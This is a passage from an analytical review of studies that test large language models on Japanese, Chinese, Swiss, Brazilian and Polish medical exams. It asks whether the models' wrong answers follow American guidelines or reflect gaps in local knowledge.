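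*Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai et al., 2023) includes a question about what a Japanese public health centre (保健所) does. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, chose a duty that belongs to Japan's quarantine stations. Both institutions are Japanese, so knowledge of the American system would not have led to this error.

A few of the 17 could still be divergent items, because public health also includes BCG vaccination and cancer screening, where American and Japanese rules differ. The team did not compare GPT-4's answers with any other country's rules, so nobody knows how many of the 17 match American practice. Given their subjects, probably only a minority do.

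GPT models show the same weakness on law in other Japanese exams. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-4o and o1-Preview Using the Certification Examination* covers four sittings of an exam for people who supervise X-ray work. GPT-4o correctly answered 30 of 40 questions on measuring X-rays, but only 10 of 40 on laws and regulations. Guessing among the five options would get about 8 right. *Potential of ChatGPT to Pass the Japanese Medical and Healthcare Professional National*, a literature review, reports that GPT-4 also did poorly on law and social welfare in the nursing exam.

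### Wrong answers that only look foreign

Some of the 33 errors that Tanaka and colleagues blamed on insufficient medical knowledge could match US practice, because a model that gives the American drug for a Japanese patient in a sense lacks medical knowledge. But the two errors that the team shows in detail don't seem to follow US practice. In one, GPT-4 recommended breathing into a paper bag for hyperventilation. Doctors in many countries once gave this advice, but it can harm patients who are breathing fast because a lung disease has lowered their oxygen.

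In the other, GPT-4 chose a sulfonylurea, an older type of diabetes tablet, for a patient whose diabetes had already damaged the eyes. The team warns that strict blood sugar control with this drug at the start of treatment can make the eye damage worse. Sulfonylureas were not the usual first choice in the United States in 2023 either.

Kasai and colleagues describe two prohibited options chosen by ChatGPT that could at first look like foreign practice. In the first question, a 75-year-old man dying of lung cancer at home begs his doctor to let him die that day. ChatGPT chose the reply that offers to help him die right away, and wrongly claimed that Japanese medical law recognizes euthanasia. No American state allows euthanasia either. Some states let a doctor prescribe a lethal drug that the patient takes without help, but only after a formal process of requests, so the answer would also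 be wrong on an American exam.

ChatGPT's answer to the second question is harder to label "American", because it also fits British guidance and American bodies disagree about it. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high readings on a glucose test, and the correct answer is to divide her food into four to six meals a day. ChatGPT chose to give glucose-lowering tablets if diet fails, which is a prohibited option in Japan because of possible harm to the baby. In Britain, NICE recommends one such tablet, metformin, as the usual next step after diet and exercise. In the United States, the American Diabetes Association prefers insulin, while the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine accepts metformin as a reasonable first choice.

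Tanaka and colleagues' use of English could have made American answers more likely. The triage study described earlier found that a model's advice followed the language of the prompt, and translating a question into English removes the Japanese that could point the model to Japan. But translation also raised GPT-3.5's score on the essential questions of the 2022 exam from 52.8% to 61.5%, in the corrected figures. The team did not run GPT-4 on the Japanese originals, so it is unknown how many errors of any kind the English versions caused or prevented.

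### Four 2025 models on 793 licensing questions

By August 2025 the best models were making far fewer mistakes. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 393 questions from the 2019 exam and all 400 from the 2025 exam, including those with images. The researchers entered the questions in Japanese, with web search off and almost no added instructions, so the prompt was close to neutral, although the language itself hinted at the country.

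All four scored above 95%, and none chose a prohibited option. In *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options*, GPT-4 had answered 12 of 15 questions with such options correctly in October 2024, while OpenAI's newer o1 answered all 15 correctly.

The four models gave 117 wrong answers in total. The physician and the medical student who reviewed them used three categories of error. The last row of the table gives the number of wrong answers outside those categories.

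| | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 29 | 35 | 31 | 22 | 117 |
| Chose extra options | 12 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 31 |
| Misread an image | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 32 |
| Chose the wrong action to take first | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| In none of these categories | 4 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 39 |

The reviewers did not attribute any errors to Japanese practice, but there may have been some, because they had no category for them and did not classify a third of the errors. They left out answers that came without an explanation, as Grok-4's often did.

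National practice had little to do with most of the classified errors. When a model misread an image, it often confused left and right. When it chose extra options, the correct one was always among them, and the reviewers thought the model had lost track of the instruction to choose one. (A model that hedged by giving both the Japanese and the American answer would also fall into this category, but the reviewers don't mention any such case.)

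The 15 errors about what to do first are more likely to involve Japanese practice, since doctors in different countries may do tests and treatments in a different order. If the reviewers classified the image errors and extra options correctly, Japanese practice could have played a part in anywhere from none to 54 of the 117 errors. The maximum is the sum of those 15 errors and the 39 unclassified ones.

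The paper also reports that three of the models scored about 99% on general questions, which test facts rather than decisions about a patient, but this figure seems to be a mistake. The paper divides by 293 general questions, while its own figures for the two exam years add up to 300. With 300, the four models scored between 95.3% and 96.7%, and 45 of the 117 errors were on general questions. Questions on law and statistics would mostly be of this type, so some of those 45 errors could be local-only failures.

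Even so, errors about Japan must have become rarer. GPT-4 made 17 of them on 262 text questions in 2023 (6.5%). On the 298 text questions of the 2025 exam, the newer models each made 7 to 10 errors of any kind (at most 3.4%). If all of these had been about Japan, the rate would still have fallen by about half. The two exams had different questions, and only GPT-4 worked from translations, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

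### Fifteen nephrology questions that every model failed

The clearest examples of errors about Japan come from an exam that Japanese kidney specialists take each year as part of renewing their board certification. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (Kitano, Masaki and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models and two older ones from the same companies on 209 of the exam's questions from 2014 to 2023. GPT-5 answered 183 correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 175, compared with 146 for GPT-4o and 131 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The instructions, written in Japanese, only introduced a nephrology question and asked for an answer with an explanation.

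All four models got the same 15 questions wrong. Two of the authors read these questions and agreed that they "frequently" depended on Japanese guidelines or Japanese data about disease, but they do not say how many did. They used no formal coding scheme, did not measure how often they agreed before discussing each question, and describe the review as a source of hypotheses. The paper lists four of the questions as representative and gives the authors' view of why the models failed.

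| Topic | Why the models failed, according to the authors | Closest match for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers in the 2019 Japanese hypertension guideline | They counted obesity as a major risk factor | General medical teaching, some European rules and an older Japanese guideline |
| Anaemia in kidney patients not on dialysis | They assumed that anaemia gets worse as kidney disease advances, and missed that about half of patients with advanced disease reach the haemoglobin target | A general trend |
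| Cancers in Japanese dialysis patients | They went by cancer patterns in the general population, and missed that urinary and genital cancers are the most common in men on dialysis | A general trend |
| Share of cardiovascular deaths due to blood pressure in EPOCH-JAPAN, a set of Japanese cohort studies | They knew that blood pressure matters but not the figure of about 40% | None identified |

**Obesity.** This question comes closest to a divergent item, because American doctors also have rules for judging risk in people with high blood pressure. The Japanese guideline places patients in tiers according to factors such as age, sex, smoking, cholesterol, diabetes and previous heart disease, but not obesity. An obese 50-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 146/92 and none of the guideline's risk factors is at low risk, but a model that counted obesity would move her up a tier.

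Kitano and colleagues say that the models relied on "international standards". These are not specifically American. American guidelines mention obesity as a common risk factor in people with hypertension, but they have no matching tiers and estimate risk with a calculator. *Diagnosis and Management of Hypertensive Heart Disease* lists the inputs to the earlier American calculator as age, sex, cholesterol, smoking and systolic blood pressure. The European rules are a better match. According to *The Impact of the 2019 European Guideline for Cardiovascular Risk Management*, they name obesity as a major risk factor in people with diabetes.

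The models may also have been following the previous Japanese guideline, from 2014, which included obesity among its risk factors. The obesity error therefore has at least three possible explanations, and an American rule is not the most convincing one.

The models' assumption on the anaemia question is correct in every country, but the question is about what a Japanese survey found on how many patients reach their target. It is a local-only item, and an American specialist who had not read the survey would probably make the same mistake.

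American statistics might have helped a model answer the cancer question correctly. Prostate cancer is the most common cancer in American men apart from skin cancer, and it is in the group listed in the answer key.

The models missed the EPOCH-JAPAN question because they lacked knowledge specific to Japan. The paper does not report which figure they chose, so it could match one from an American study, but there is no evidence that it does.

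Three of the four examples are therefore local-only failures, and the fourth is ambiguous. The models may have been biased towards international medicine in all four, as Kitano and colleagues suggest. But relying on general knowledge when a question needs Japanese knowledge is different from following an American rule.

### Do local questions make up more of the remaining errors?

Scores on the nephrology questions have risen quickly. In *Performance of o1 pro and GPT-4 in Self-Assessment Questions*, Noda, Yuasa and colleagues (2025) gave the same 209 questions to GPT-4 and o1 pro in December 2024. GPT-4 missed 102 and o1 pro missed 39. GPT-5 missed 26. If models learn general medicine faster than Japanese rules and statistics, a growing share of the remaining errors should be about Japan.

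In Kitano and colleagues' results, the 15 questions that every model failed account for 19% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors, 24% of GPT-4o's, 44% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 58% of GPT-5's. This rise is not evidence for this claim, because the share has to rise when the number of shared failures stays at 15 and the total number of errors falls. The percentages would have been the same if all 15 questions had been about anatomy. The four listed examples alone make up 15% of GPT-5's errors, and no one has reviewed the 11 errors that GPT-5 made on other questions.

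A fairer test would group the questions before looking at the answers. The nephrology team grouped them by subject, but not by whether they depend on Japanese practice. On salt, water and acid balance, where the physiology is the same everywhere, GPT-4o answered 14 of 23 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 22. On hypertension and vascular disease, where national guidelines probably matter more, GPT-4o answered 12 of 18 correctly and GPT-5 only 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 13, as did o1 pro in the earlier study.

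That is what one would expect if questions based on national guidelines were harder to learn. But 18 questions are very few, and some surely have nothing to do with Japan. The models also failed to improve on urology and inherited kidney cysts, where there is no obvious reason to suspect national differences. Local questions may plausibly make up a growing share of the errors, but the evidence is weak and doesn't separate errors that match US practice from other errors.

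The two licensing exam studies cannot settle the question either, because only Tanaka and colleagues had a category for errors about Japan. But both teams published the models' answers, so a clinician who knows the Japanese and American guidelines could tag the questions as divergent, local-only or neither, and count how many of GPT-4's 56 errors and the newer models' 117 fall into each group.

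## What have error analyses of Chinese exams found?

In one study of a Chinese exam, reviewers put 33 of GPT-5's 140 wrong answers in a separate category for answers that follow foreign guidelines. That category covers any non-Chinese guideline, though, and the example given for it contradicts American guidance. Other Chinese studies use broader categories, such as "regional policy", or have no category for national practice.

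### Four models on a radiation oncology exam

In *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) used questions for the exam that radiation oncologists in China take to move from resident to attending physician. Cancer treatment is a promising subject for this kind of study because the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology (CSCO) guidelines sometimes recommend different drugs or a different order of treatments from those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Some cancers, such as nasopharyngeal carcinoma, are also far more common in China.

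The 562 questions came from publicly available mock exams, so the answer key is from the question bank and is not official. In November 2025, Zhou and colleagues entered each question once, in a new session, through the models' ordinary web interfaces with web search switched off. They used a country prompt that asked the model to act as a radiation oncologist preparing for the Chinese exam and to follow standard Chinese practice and national guidelines. Any American answers GPT-5 gave were therefore contrary to its instructions.

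| | Correct in Chinese | Correct in English | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max (Alibaba) | 86.3% | 83.3% | −17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.2% | 80.8% | −25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 82.6% | 82.2% | −2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 75.1% | 76.2% | +6 |

The pass mark is 60%, so all four models passed easily. Zhou and colleagues report that the two Chinese models together scored 85.8% and the other two 78.8%, and suggest that the Chinese models know Chinese medicine better. But GPT-5 accounts for most of that gap. On the Chinese version, Gemini answered 42 more questions correctly than GPT-5 and only 21 fewer than Qwen.

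The same problem affects their comparison of recall and reasoning. Two senior radiation oncologists sorted the questions into 346 that test recall of a fact, dose or guideline clause, and 216 that require reasoning about a patient. GPT-5 scored 71.4% on recall and 81.0% on reasoning, as one would expect of a model that reasons well but hasn't learned the Chinese rules. Gemini did better on recall (84.4%) than on reasoning (79.6%), and its recall score was almost the same as Qwen's 85.3%. If a shortage of Chinese text in the training data explains GPT-5's weak recall, it is not clear why Gemini doesn't have the same weakness.

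A radiation oncologist who had trained in China also took the test and scored 81.3%. The oncologist missed 105 questions, only 35 fewer than GPT-5, and presumably not from following American guidelines. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that one person is a poor baseline, but the result suggests that many of these questions are hard.

### Is the Chinese language the cause?

Difficulty reading Chinese doesn't explain GPT-5's low score, because it did about as well when the questions were translated into English. It answered 428 questions correctly in English and 422 in Chinese, a difference well within chance (p = 0.655). A radiation oncologist with 15 years of experience translated the questions, and a second one checked the translation.

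GPT-5 answered only six more questions correctly in English than in Chinese, but its results probably changed on many more. Zhou and colleagues compared the two versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. If their software applied the usual form of the test, a net gain of six and a p-value of 0.655 imply that about 125 results changed. GPT-5 would then have corrected about 65 of its 140 Chinese errors in English and made about 60 new ones.

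A model that had firmly learned an American dose would probably give it in both languages. If nearly half of the errors disappeared in translation, many of them were more likely guesses or near-ties between two options. Because the team asked each question only once per language, nobody can tell how many of these changes came from the language rather than from ordinary variation between runs.

The Chinese models did worse in English, and DeepSeek's drop of 25 correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Zhou and colleagues correctly conclude that translation did not close the gap between the Chinese pair and the other two models, but the gap did narrow from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8, almost entirely because the Chinese models' scores fell. These models may recall Chinese medical facts more easily when the question uses Chinese terms. Some of the mock questions may also have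 been in their training data, in which case translation would have removed the familiar wording.

### How the reviewers classified GPT-5's errors

Zhou and colleagues analyzed GPT-5's errors because it had the lowest score. Two senior radiation oncologists independently read its explanations on the Chinese version and assigned each error to one of three categories. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.856 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce).

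| Category | Definition | Errors | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source discrepancy | GPT-5 gave a correct Western statistic that is wrong for China | 16 | How many cancers start in the head and neck |
| Guideline variance | GPT-5 followed an international or general protocol that differs from Chinese guidelines or textbooks | 33 | Radiation dose for a testicular cancer |
| Hallucination and logic error | GPT-5 got a basic medical fact wrong or reasoned badly about the case | 27 | The most common form of small-cell lung cancer |

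Zhou and colleagues call the first two categories "extrinsic" because these errors come from a mismatch between sources, not from the model's reasoning. The two categories account for 49 of the 76 coded errors (64.5%).

High agreement means that the two reviewers applied the categories in the same way, but the categories could still be wrong. The lung cancer example is debatable. GPT-5 answered "oat cell", while the correct answer in the key is "intermediate cell". The reviewers called this a hallucination, but they described "oat cell" as a historical term in their note, so GPT-5 may have repeated an old textbook instead of inventing something.

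There is also no comparison group, because nobody coded Qwen's 77 errors on the Chinese version. If a similar share of them matched foreign guidelines, the category would reflect how often Chinese exam keys differ from the rest of the literature more than anything particular to American models.

### How common were guideline conflicts?

GPT-5 gave 140 wrong answers, but the reviewers coded only 76. They left out the other 64 because GPT-5 had given no explanation or an unclear one. The study's percentages describe only the coded errors and could be quite different for all 140.

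Guideline variance accounts for at least 33 of the 140 errors, if none of the 64 uncoded errors belongs to that category, and at most 97, if all of them do.

| Category | Share of the 76 coded errors | Lowest share of all 140 | Highest share of all 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source discrepancy | 21.1% | 11.4% | 57.1% |
| Guideline variance | 43.4% | 23.6% | 69.3% |
| Hallucination and logic error | 35.5% | 19.3% | 65.0% |
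| The first two combined ("extrinsic") | 64.5% | 35.0% | 80.7% |

These are limits, not estimates, and the extremes are unlikely. "Extrinsic" errors would be a majority of the 140 if they made up at least 22 of the 64 uncoded errors, or about one in three, which seems plausible. Guideline conflicts alone would be a majority only if they made up at least 38 of the 64, or 59%, which is a higher rate than the reviewers found among the errors they could read.

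The uncoded errors probably aren't a random sample. An explanation that two specialists cannot follow may well come from confused reasoning, which would put the true share of guideline conflicts below 43.4%. But an answer with no explanation might just as easily be a dose that GPT-5 reproduced from a foreign guideline.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that most failures "in international models like GPT-5" came from discrepancies between Western and Chinese guidelines. Their figures don't support this. Guideline variance accounts for less than half of even the coded errors, and makes up a majority only when combined with the 16 errors about statistics. They also didn't code any of Gemini's errors.

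The definition of guideline variance also covers much more than American practice. It includes NCCN guidelines, which are American but used by doctors in many countries, along with other international protocols and "general evidence-based" ones. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many of the 33 answers agree with NCCN. An answer could be in this category because it follows a European guideline, or because the Chinese textbook behind the answer key differs from guidelines elsewhere.

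### The seminoma dose is not American

Readers can check the published example of guideline variance, which is a question about the dose of radiotherapy, in grays (Gy), for seminoma. This testicular cancer is very sensitive to radiation. After surgery to remove the testicle, some patients receive radiotherapy to the lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen in case the cancer has spread there.

GPT-5 chose a radiation dose of 40 to 45 Gy for testicular cancer, but the answer key gives 20 to 30 Gy. Zhou and colleagues describe the lower dose as the standard preventive dose in China for stage I disease, when the cancer has not spread beyond the testicle. They attribute GPT-5's answer to international protocols for high-risk or relapsed patients.

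American guidance matches the Chinese answer key. For stage I seminoma, the first 2022 edition of NCCN's testicular cancer guideline gives a dose of 20 or 25.5 Gy (NCCN, 2021), and NCCN (2015) had already listed 20 Gy. The review *Radiotherapy treatment planning for testicular seminoma* also recommends 20 Gy, in ten sessions.

GPT-5's answer would be too high by American standards even if it had assumed the patient had more advanced disease. In the 2022 edition, the dose is 30 Gy for stage IIA, when the cancer has reached small lymph nodes in the abdomen, and 36 Gy for selected patients in stage IIB, when the nodes are somewhat larger. British guidance doesn't match the answer either. The Royal College of Radiologists' *seminoma radiotherapy dose fractionation fourth edition* gives 30 Gy for selected patients in both stages.

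This error therefore does not match US guidance. NCCN has issued newer editions since 2022, including one in 2025, and a complete check would use the edition in force when GPT-5 took the test. But for the error to match a newer edition, NCCN would have had to roughly double a dose that had stood for years, while warning about the long-term harm of radiation in these patients.

American influence would more likely have led a model to choose surveillance over radiotherapy. After surgery for stage I seminoma, NCCN strongly prefers surveillance, which means regular check-ups and no immediate treatment. A model could have made that mistake if the exam had asked what to do next for such a patient and the key had been radiotherapy, but the question was about the dose.

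The cause of the error is less clear. GPT-5 may have learned 40 to 45 Gy as the normal dose, which would be a knowledge gap, or it may have learned the correct dose but misread the case as relapsed disease, which would be a reasoning error. Either explanation would move the answer out of the "extrinsic" group and reduce the total from 49 to 48.

One misclassified error hardly changes a percentage, but authors usually choose a clear case as their example, so some of the other 32 may also fail the same check. Zhou and colleagues have published the questions, GPT-5's original answers and the category of each coded error. A radiation oncologist could compare all 33 guideline conflicts with the NCCN edition in force in late 2025 and count how many match.

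### An American cancer statistic

The published example of a data source discrepancy has a much clearer American origin. Asked what share of all cancers start in the head and neck, GPT-5 answered "less than 5%" and cited the American Cancer Society. The answer in the key is 5% to 10%, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher figure to China's higher rate of nasopharyngeal carcinoma and similar cancers.

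In this case, GPT-5 chose the option that fits the American figure and named an American source in its explanation. Both suggest American influence but don't prove it, because a model can attach a citation to an answer it chose for another reason. None of the Japanese examples described earlier has such a direct link to the United States.

Even so, it is not strictly a US-matching error, because the share of cancers in one part of the body is not a guideline, drug name, threshold or schedule. Doctors in Ohio and Guangzhou could treat the same throat cancer in the same way and still answer this question differently. A wrong national statistic might lead a model to underestimate how likely a disease is, while a foreign dose could go straight into a treatment plan, so anyone who counts both kinds of error should report them separately.

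The 16 errors in this category may not all involve American data either. The definition refers to "Western" data, with American cancer registries only as an example.

### Other explanations for GPT-5's low score

Zhou and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They call their explanation of the errors a hypothesis and list several other factors that might have affected the results.

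They tested only one set of instructions, with no neutral prompt for comparison, so it is unknown how many American answers, if any, the request for Chinese practice prevented. A model could also have lost marks because it handles long instructions badly.

Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test questions during training, is harder to dismiss than they suggest. They searched online for the questions and found no direct matches, but they also describe the question bank as publicly available. They add that no model reproduced the bank's explanations word for word, which is weak evidence against contamination because a model can remember that an answer was "C" without remembering why. Chinese developers probably collect more Chinese exam material than American developers do. If so, Qwen and DeepSeek could have gained an advantage unrelated to guidelines.

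The training data of GPT-5 and Gemini are also secret, so Zhou and colleagues use the developer's country as a stand-in for what a model was trained on. The guideline-naming test in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, described earlier, gives some support to this approach. But Gemini's good recall score in the radiation oncology study shows that country alone is not a reliable guide to a model's training data.

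The study makes it likely that GPT-5 based some answers on non-Chinese sources even after it was told to follow Chinese ones. It is unknown how many of these answers came from American sources, but among the coded guideline conflicts, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 32.

### "Regional policy" in the licensing exam

Researchers have looked for country-specific errors on Chinese exams since at least May 2023. That month, Tong, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in global health equity*, gave GPT-4 160 randomly chosen questions from the 2022 national licensing exam for doctors. They pasted in each question and asked for an answer and an explanation, which is close to a neutral prompt. GPT-4 answered 130 correctly in Chinese and 138 in English.

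The team attributed 5 of GPT-4's 30 errors in Chinese (16.7%) and 6 of its 22 errors in English (27.3%) to China's "specific regional policies and regulations". The percentage is higher in English mainly because GPT-4 made fewer other errors in that language. As a share of all 160 questions, these errors made up 3.1% in Chinese and 3.8% in English.

Most of these errors probably come from questions about China-specific rules, because the licensing exam tests health regulations as a separate subject. Tong and colleagues do not compare the wrong answers with another country's rules, so their study shows only that GPT-4 made a handful of mistakes about Chinese policy in 2023. Developers have since replaced that model several times.

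Their finding that GPT-4 did significantly better in English (p = 0.04) also looks doubtful, because directly comparing 130 and 138 correct answers out of 160 gives a p-value above 0.2. The odds ratio they report, 2.99, instead fits a test of whether GPT-4 tended to miss the same questions in both languages. If it comes from that test, GPT-4 missed 8 questions in both languages, 22 only in Chinese and 14 only in English. Most of its errors would then have depended on the language or on chance, much like GPT-5's two years later.

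A larger study of the same exam found no particular weakness on policy questions. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, tested seven models on all 600 questions from 2023 and separated 28 on policy and ethics from the rest. GPT-4o answered 24 of the 28 correctly (85.7%), more than any of the five Chinese models, and scored slightly lower on the other questions (83.7%). With only 28 questions, the ranking could easily be due to chance, but a model that regularly applied American rules to Chinese policy should have done worse.

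The team also compared which questions the models missed. Baichuan, the best Chinese model in the test, correctly answered 62 of the 97 questions that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o correctly answered 45 of the 80 that Baichuan missed. Two models with different training will miss different questions, so these counts can't show whether local knowledge or guidelines contributed to the difference. Yao and colleagues did not code the errors by cause.

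GPT-4o scored lower in English (81.0%) than in Chinese (83.8%). The team attributes the drop to translation errors, since they had used machine translation and then had a bilingual scholar check it. In *From algorithms to operating room* (2025), a study of the Chinese exam for attending anaesthetists, GPT-4's error rate was almost the same in Chinese (31.6%) and English (30.5%), and the reviewers traced no errors to translation. Across these exams, using English changed the scores of OpenAI's models by between −2.8 and +5.0 percentage points, with no consistent benefit.

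### Newer studies with broader categories

More recent Chinese studies confirm that Chinese models tend to score higher, but barely explain why. The anaesthesia study classifies errors as logical, informational, statistical or ambiguous answers. A dose that follows American practice would count as an informational error, like any other wrong fact. *Tests of large language models' medical competence and application* (2026) reports average scores of 90.4% for Chinese models and 84.3% for English-language ones on a rehabilitation exam, but divides the errors only into theory and clinical cases.

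The closest thing to a newer error analysis is *From knowledge to judgment* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,440 wrong answers that three Chinese and two American models gave on questions from the 2025 nurse licensing exam. One category, "cultural/linguistic errors", which includes misunderstood Chinese medical terms and gaps in knowledge of how the Chinese health system works, accounts for 3.2% of the Chinese models' errors and 15.8% of the American models'.

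There is reason to doubt these figures. The instructions told each model to reply only with the letter of an option, so the reviewers usually had to decide from that letter alone whether an error came from a misunderstood Chinese term, a missing fact or bad reasoning.

The study's figures for cultural and linguistic errors are also inconsistent. It reports 12.0% for all five models combined. But its figures for three of the other categories imply that the American models produced about 40% of the 1,440 errors, and with that mix, 3.2% and 15.8% would average about 8%.

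The American models scored only slightly below the Chinese models on ethics and regulations, where national rules should matter most. The six leading models, three from each country, scored between 82.0% and 85.0% on these 156 questions, the narrowest range of any subject in the exam. The range was widest in psychiatric nursing, from 61.9% to 68.1%. Zhan and colleagues link the low scores there to questions about communication with patients.

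## What do exams in other countries show?

In exam studies from Switzerland, Brazil, Poland, Britain and several African countries, only one published wrong answer clearly agrees with an American rule, and the match is probably accidental. The Swiss and Brazilian teams examined individual errors, while the other teams reported scores, sometimes by subject or question type. A model can score lower on a foreign exam than on the American one without making any errors that match American practice, because the foreign questions may be harder, less familiar or about local law.

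### Switzerland: what counts as a context error?

Swiss medical students can take their licensing exam in German, French or Italian. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* used 114 practice questions without images, which professional translators had put into all three languages. Most models did worse in Italian. Differences in national practice don't explain the gap, because each question has the same correct answer in every language.

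The two best of the five models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an average of 87%, and GPT-4o, with 84%. In early 2025 the team re-entered the questions that these two had missed, in German, and asked for an explanation as well as an answer. With English instructions, GPT-4o still missed 12 questions and Claude 13. Two doctors and a final-year medical student then sorted the errors into three groups:

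- **Reasoning errors.** The model ignored part of the question, gave one detail too much weight, or stated the right facts and drew the wrong conclusion.
- **Factual errors.** The model got a fact wrong, medical or otherwise.
- **Context errors.** The model misunderstood Swiss circumstances, such as public health matters or what doctors handle outside hospital.

The paper's text describes one context error but doesn't say how many there were. In 14 of GPT-4o's 25 errors, the model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion, and the paper gives three more as examples of other types. If each error had only one label, at most 8 were context errors.

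In the published example, parents phone a doctor's practice at five in the afternoon. Their two-year-old son has just had his first seizure, which lasted three minutes, and now seems tired and feverish. According to the answer key, the doctor should see him at the practice the same day to look for the source of the fever. Claude answered that he should go straight to an emergency centre, because "it is the first episode of a seizure, which requires a thorough work-up". The reviewers explain that Swiss family doctors offer urgent appointments for such cases, and that the correct answer varies by country. They also label the question a "subject for discussion", since a Swiss candidate could reasonably hesitate between the two options.

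Claude's answer doesn't clearly follow an American rule. In its guideline on simple febrile seizures, the American Academy of Pediatrics advises doctors to look for the cause of the fever, which is also the purpose of the appointment in the answer key. Many American practices would probably send the boy to an emergency department at that hour, but so would practices in other countries where same-day appointments are scarce. Still, the error resembles those in the triage study described earlier, in which a model recommended the emergency room much more often when an English prompt named no place.

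One question asks which additional vaccine is needed by a four-year-old boy with moderate eczema who has had every vaccine in the Swiss schedule. The answer key lists chickenpox, but GPT-4o chose influenza. At the time, in January 2025, the CDC recommended a yearly influenza vaccine for everyone aged six months or over. GPT-4o's answer therefore meets the definition of a US-matching error, although the reviewers considered the key out of date.

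It is still a poor example. GPT-4o's explanation was that the boy's "impaired skin barrier" raises his risk of infection, and it cited only Swiss recommendations. The American schedule also included the chickenpox vaccine, so an American doctor would have had no reason to reject the answer in the key.

### Brazil: tuberculosis and high-risk pregnancy

The Brazilian exam, ENAMED, follows national guidelines. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* tested ten leading models on the 99 valid questions from the 2026 exam, five times each. Instructions in Portuguese told the models to choose one option and justify it. Average scores ranged from 73.7% for GPT-4o mini to 97.0% for Charcot, a medical system from the Brazilian company Voa Health.

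The team found nine questions on which at least three models chose the same wrong option in all five runs. The paper discusses the models' explanations for five of these questions.

One of the five depends on advice from Brazil's Ministry of Health. It concerns a patient who had abandoned treatment for tuberculosis and whose rapid molecular test and sputum microscopy gave conflicting results. The rapid test can detect dead bacteria left over from the earlier illness, so a positive result doesn't prove that the disease is active. The ministry recommends growing the bacteria from a sputum sample and testing which drugs still work. Seven of the ten models chose the same wrong option. Several, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed restarting the standard drugs too early or repeating the rapid test.

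This error is about a Brazilian protocol, but it doesn't match American practice. American guidance also calls for culture and drug-sensitivity testing in patients with tuberculosis, and both matter more after previous treatment, so a US-trained reader would probably have chosen the correct answer.

Another question is about fluid around the lung, probably caused by tuberculosis. Eight models chose the same wrong option. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured a CT scan and a chest drain, while Charcot usually chose the answer in the key, a bedside ultrasound and a needle sample of the fluid. American doctors would normally start with a needle sample too.

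The best candidate for an error that follows American practice is on a question about which pregnant woman needs high-risk antenatal care. The answer key says a woman with malaria in the third trimester, but seven models chose a woman expecting twins, each with its own placenta and sac. American doctors might make the same choice, since they rarely see malaria and treat twin pregnancies as higher risk, but so might doctors in almost any country without much malaria. British guidance also gives women expecting twins specialist care, and no American guideline treats malaria in pregnancy as routine.

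The other two questions have little to do with national practice. In one, seven models mistook inherited short stature for delayed growth. In the other, which was about the health knowledge of indigenous peoples, all ten models chose an option that the exam authority later accepted as correct.

The study doesn't show that Charcot came first because of Brazilian guidelines. Its lead over GPT-5 is fewer than three questions per exam, which could be due to chance. Voa Health also doesn't disclose how Charcot works, including whether it looks up Brazilian guidelines before answering.

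### Poland: the same wrong answer in two languages

Grzybowski and colleagues come closest to predicting errors that match US practice. Besides the lean towards English-speaking countries' guidelines mentioned earlier, they suggest that a model may answer the same case differently in different languages because it has learned different national practices. However, they did not check wrong answers for either effect.

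Their data do allow a rough test of the effect of language. Poland's exam centre publishes expert English translations of its licensing exams, but not of its specialist exams. The team compared the Polish and English versions of 13 exams for medical graduates, question by question. The table shows the results for three of the models as percentages of all questions.

| | Correct only in Polish | Correct only in English | Same wrong option in both | Different wrong options |
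|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 5.5% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Bielik 11B (a Polish model) | 13.3% | 7.9% | 21.5% | 8.3% |

If English wording drew models towards American or British guidelines, they should lose correct answers in English. GPT-4o lost slightly more correct answers than it gained, but Llama gained more than it lost. These figures also depend on each model's general skill in each language, which could hide a small effect of guidelines. Grzybowski and colleagues conclude that a model's choice may be fairly random when it is uncertain.

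The errors that GPT-4o made in both languages look much less random. It chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, whereas random choices among the four wrong options would match 25% of the time. Something in the question or in what GPT-4o had learned must have favoured that option. A foreign guideline could have this effect, but so could a common misconception, a well-written distractor or a mistake in the answer key. About 160 of the roughly 2,500 usable questions in the 13 exams fall into this group. The dataset is public, so a Polish doctor who knows American guidelines could check all 160.

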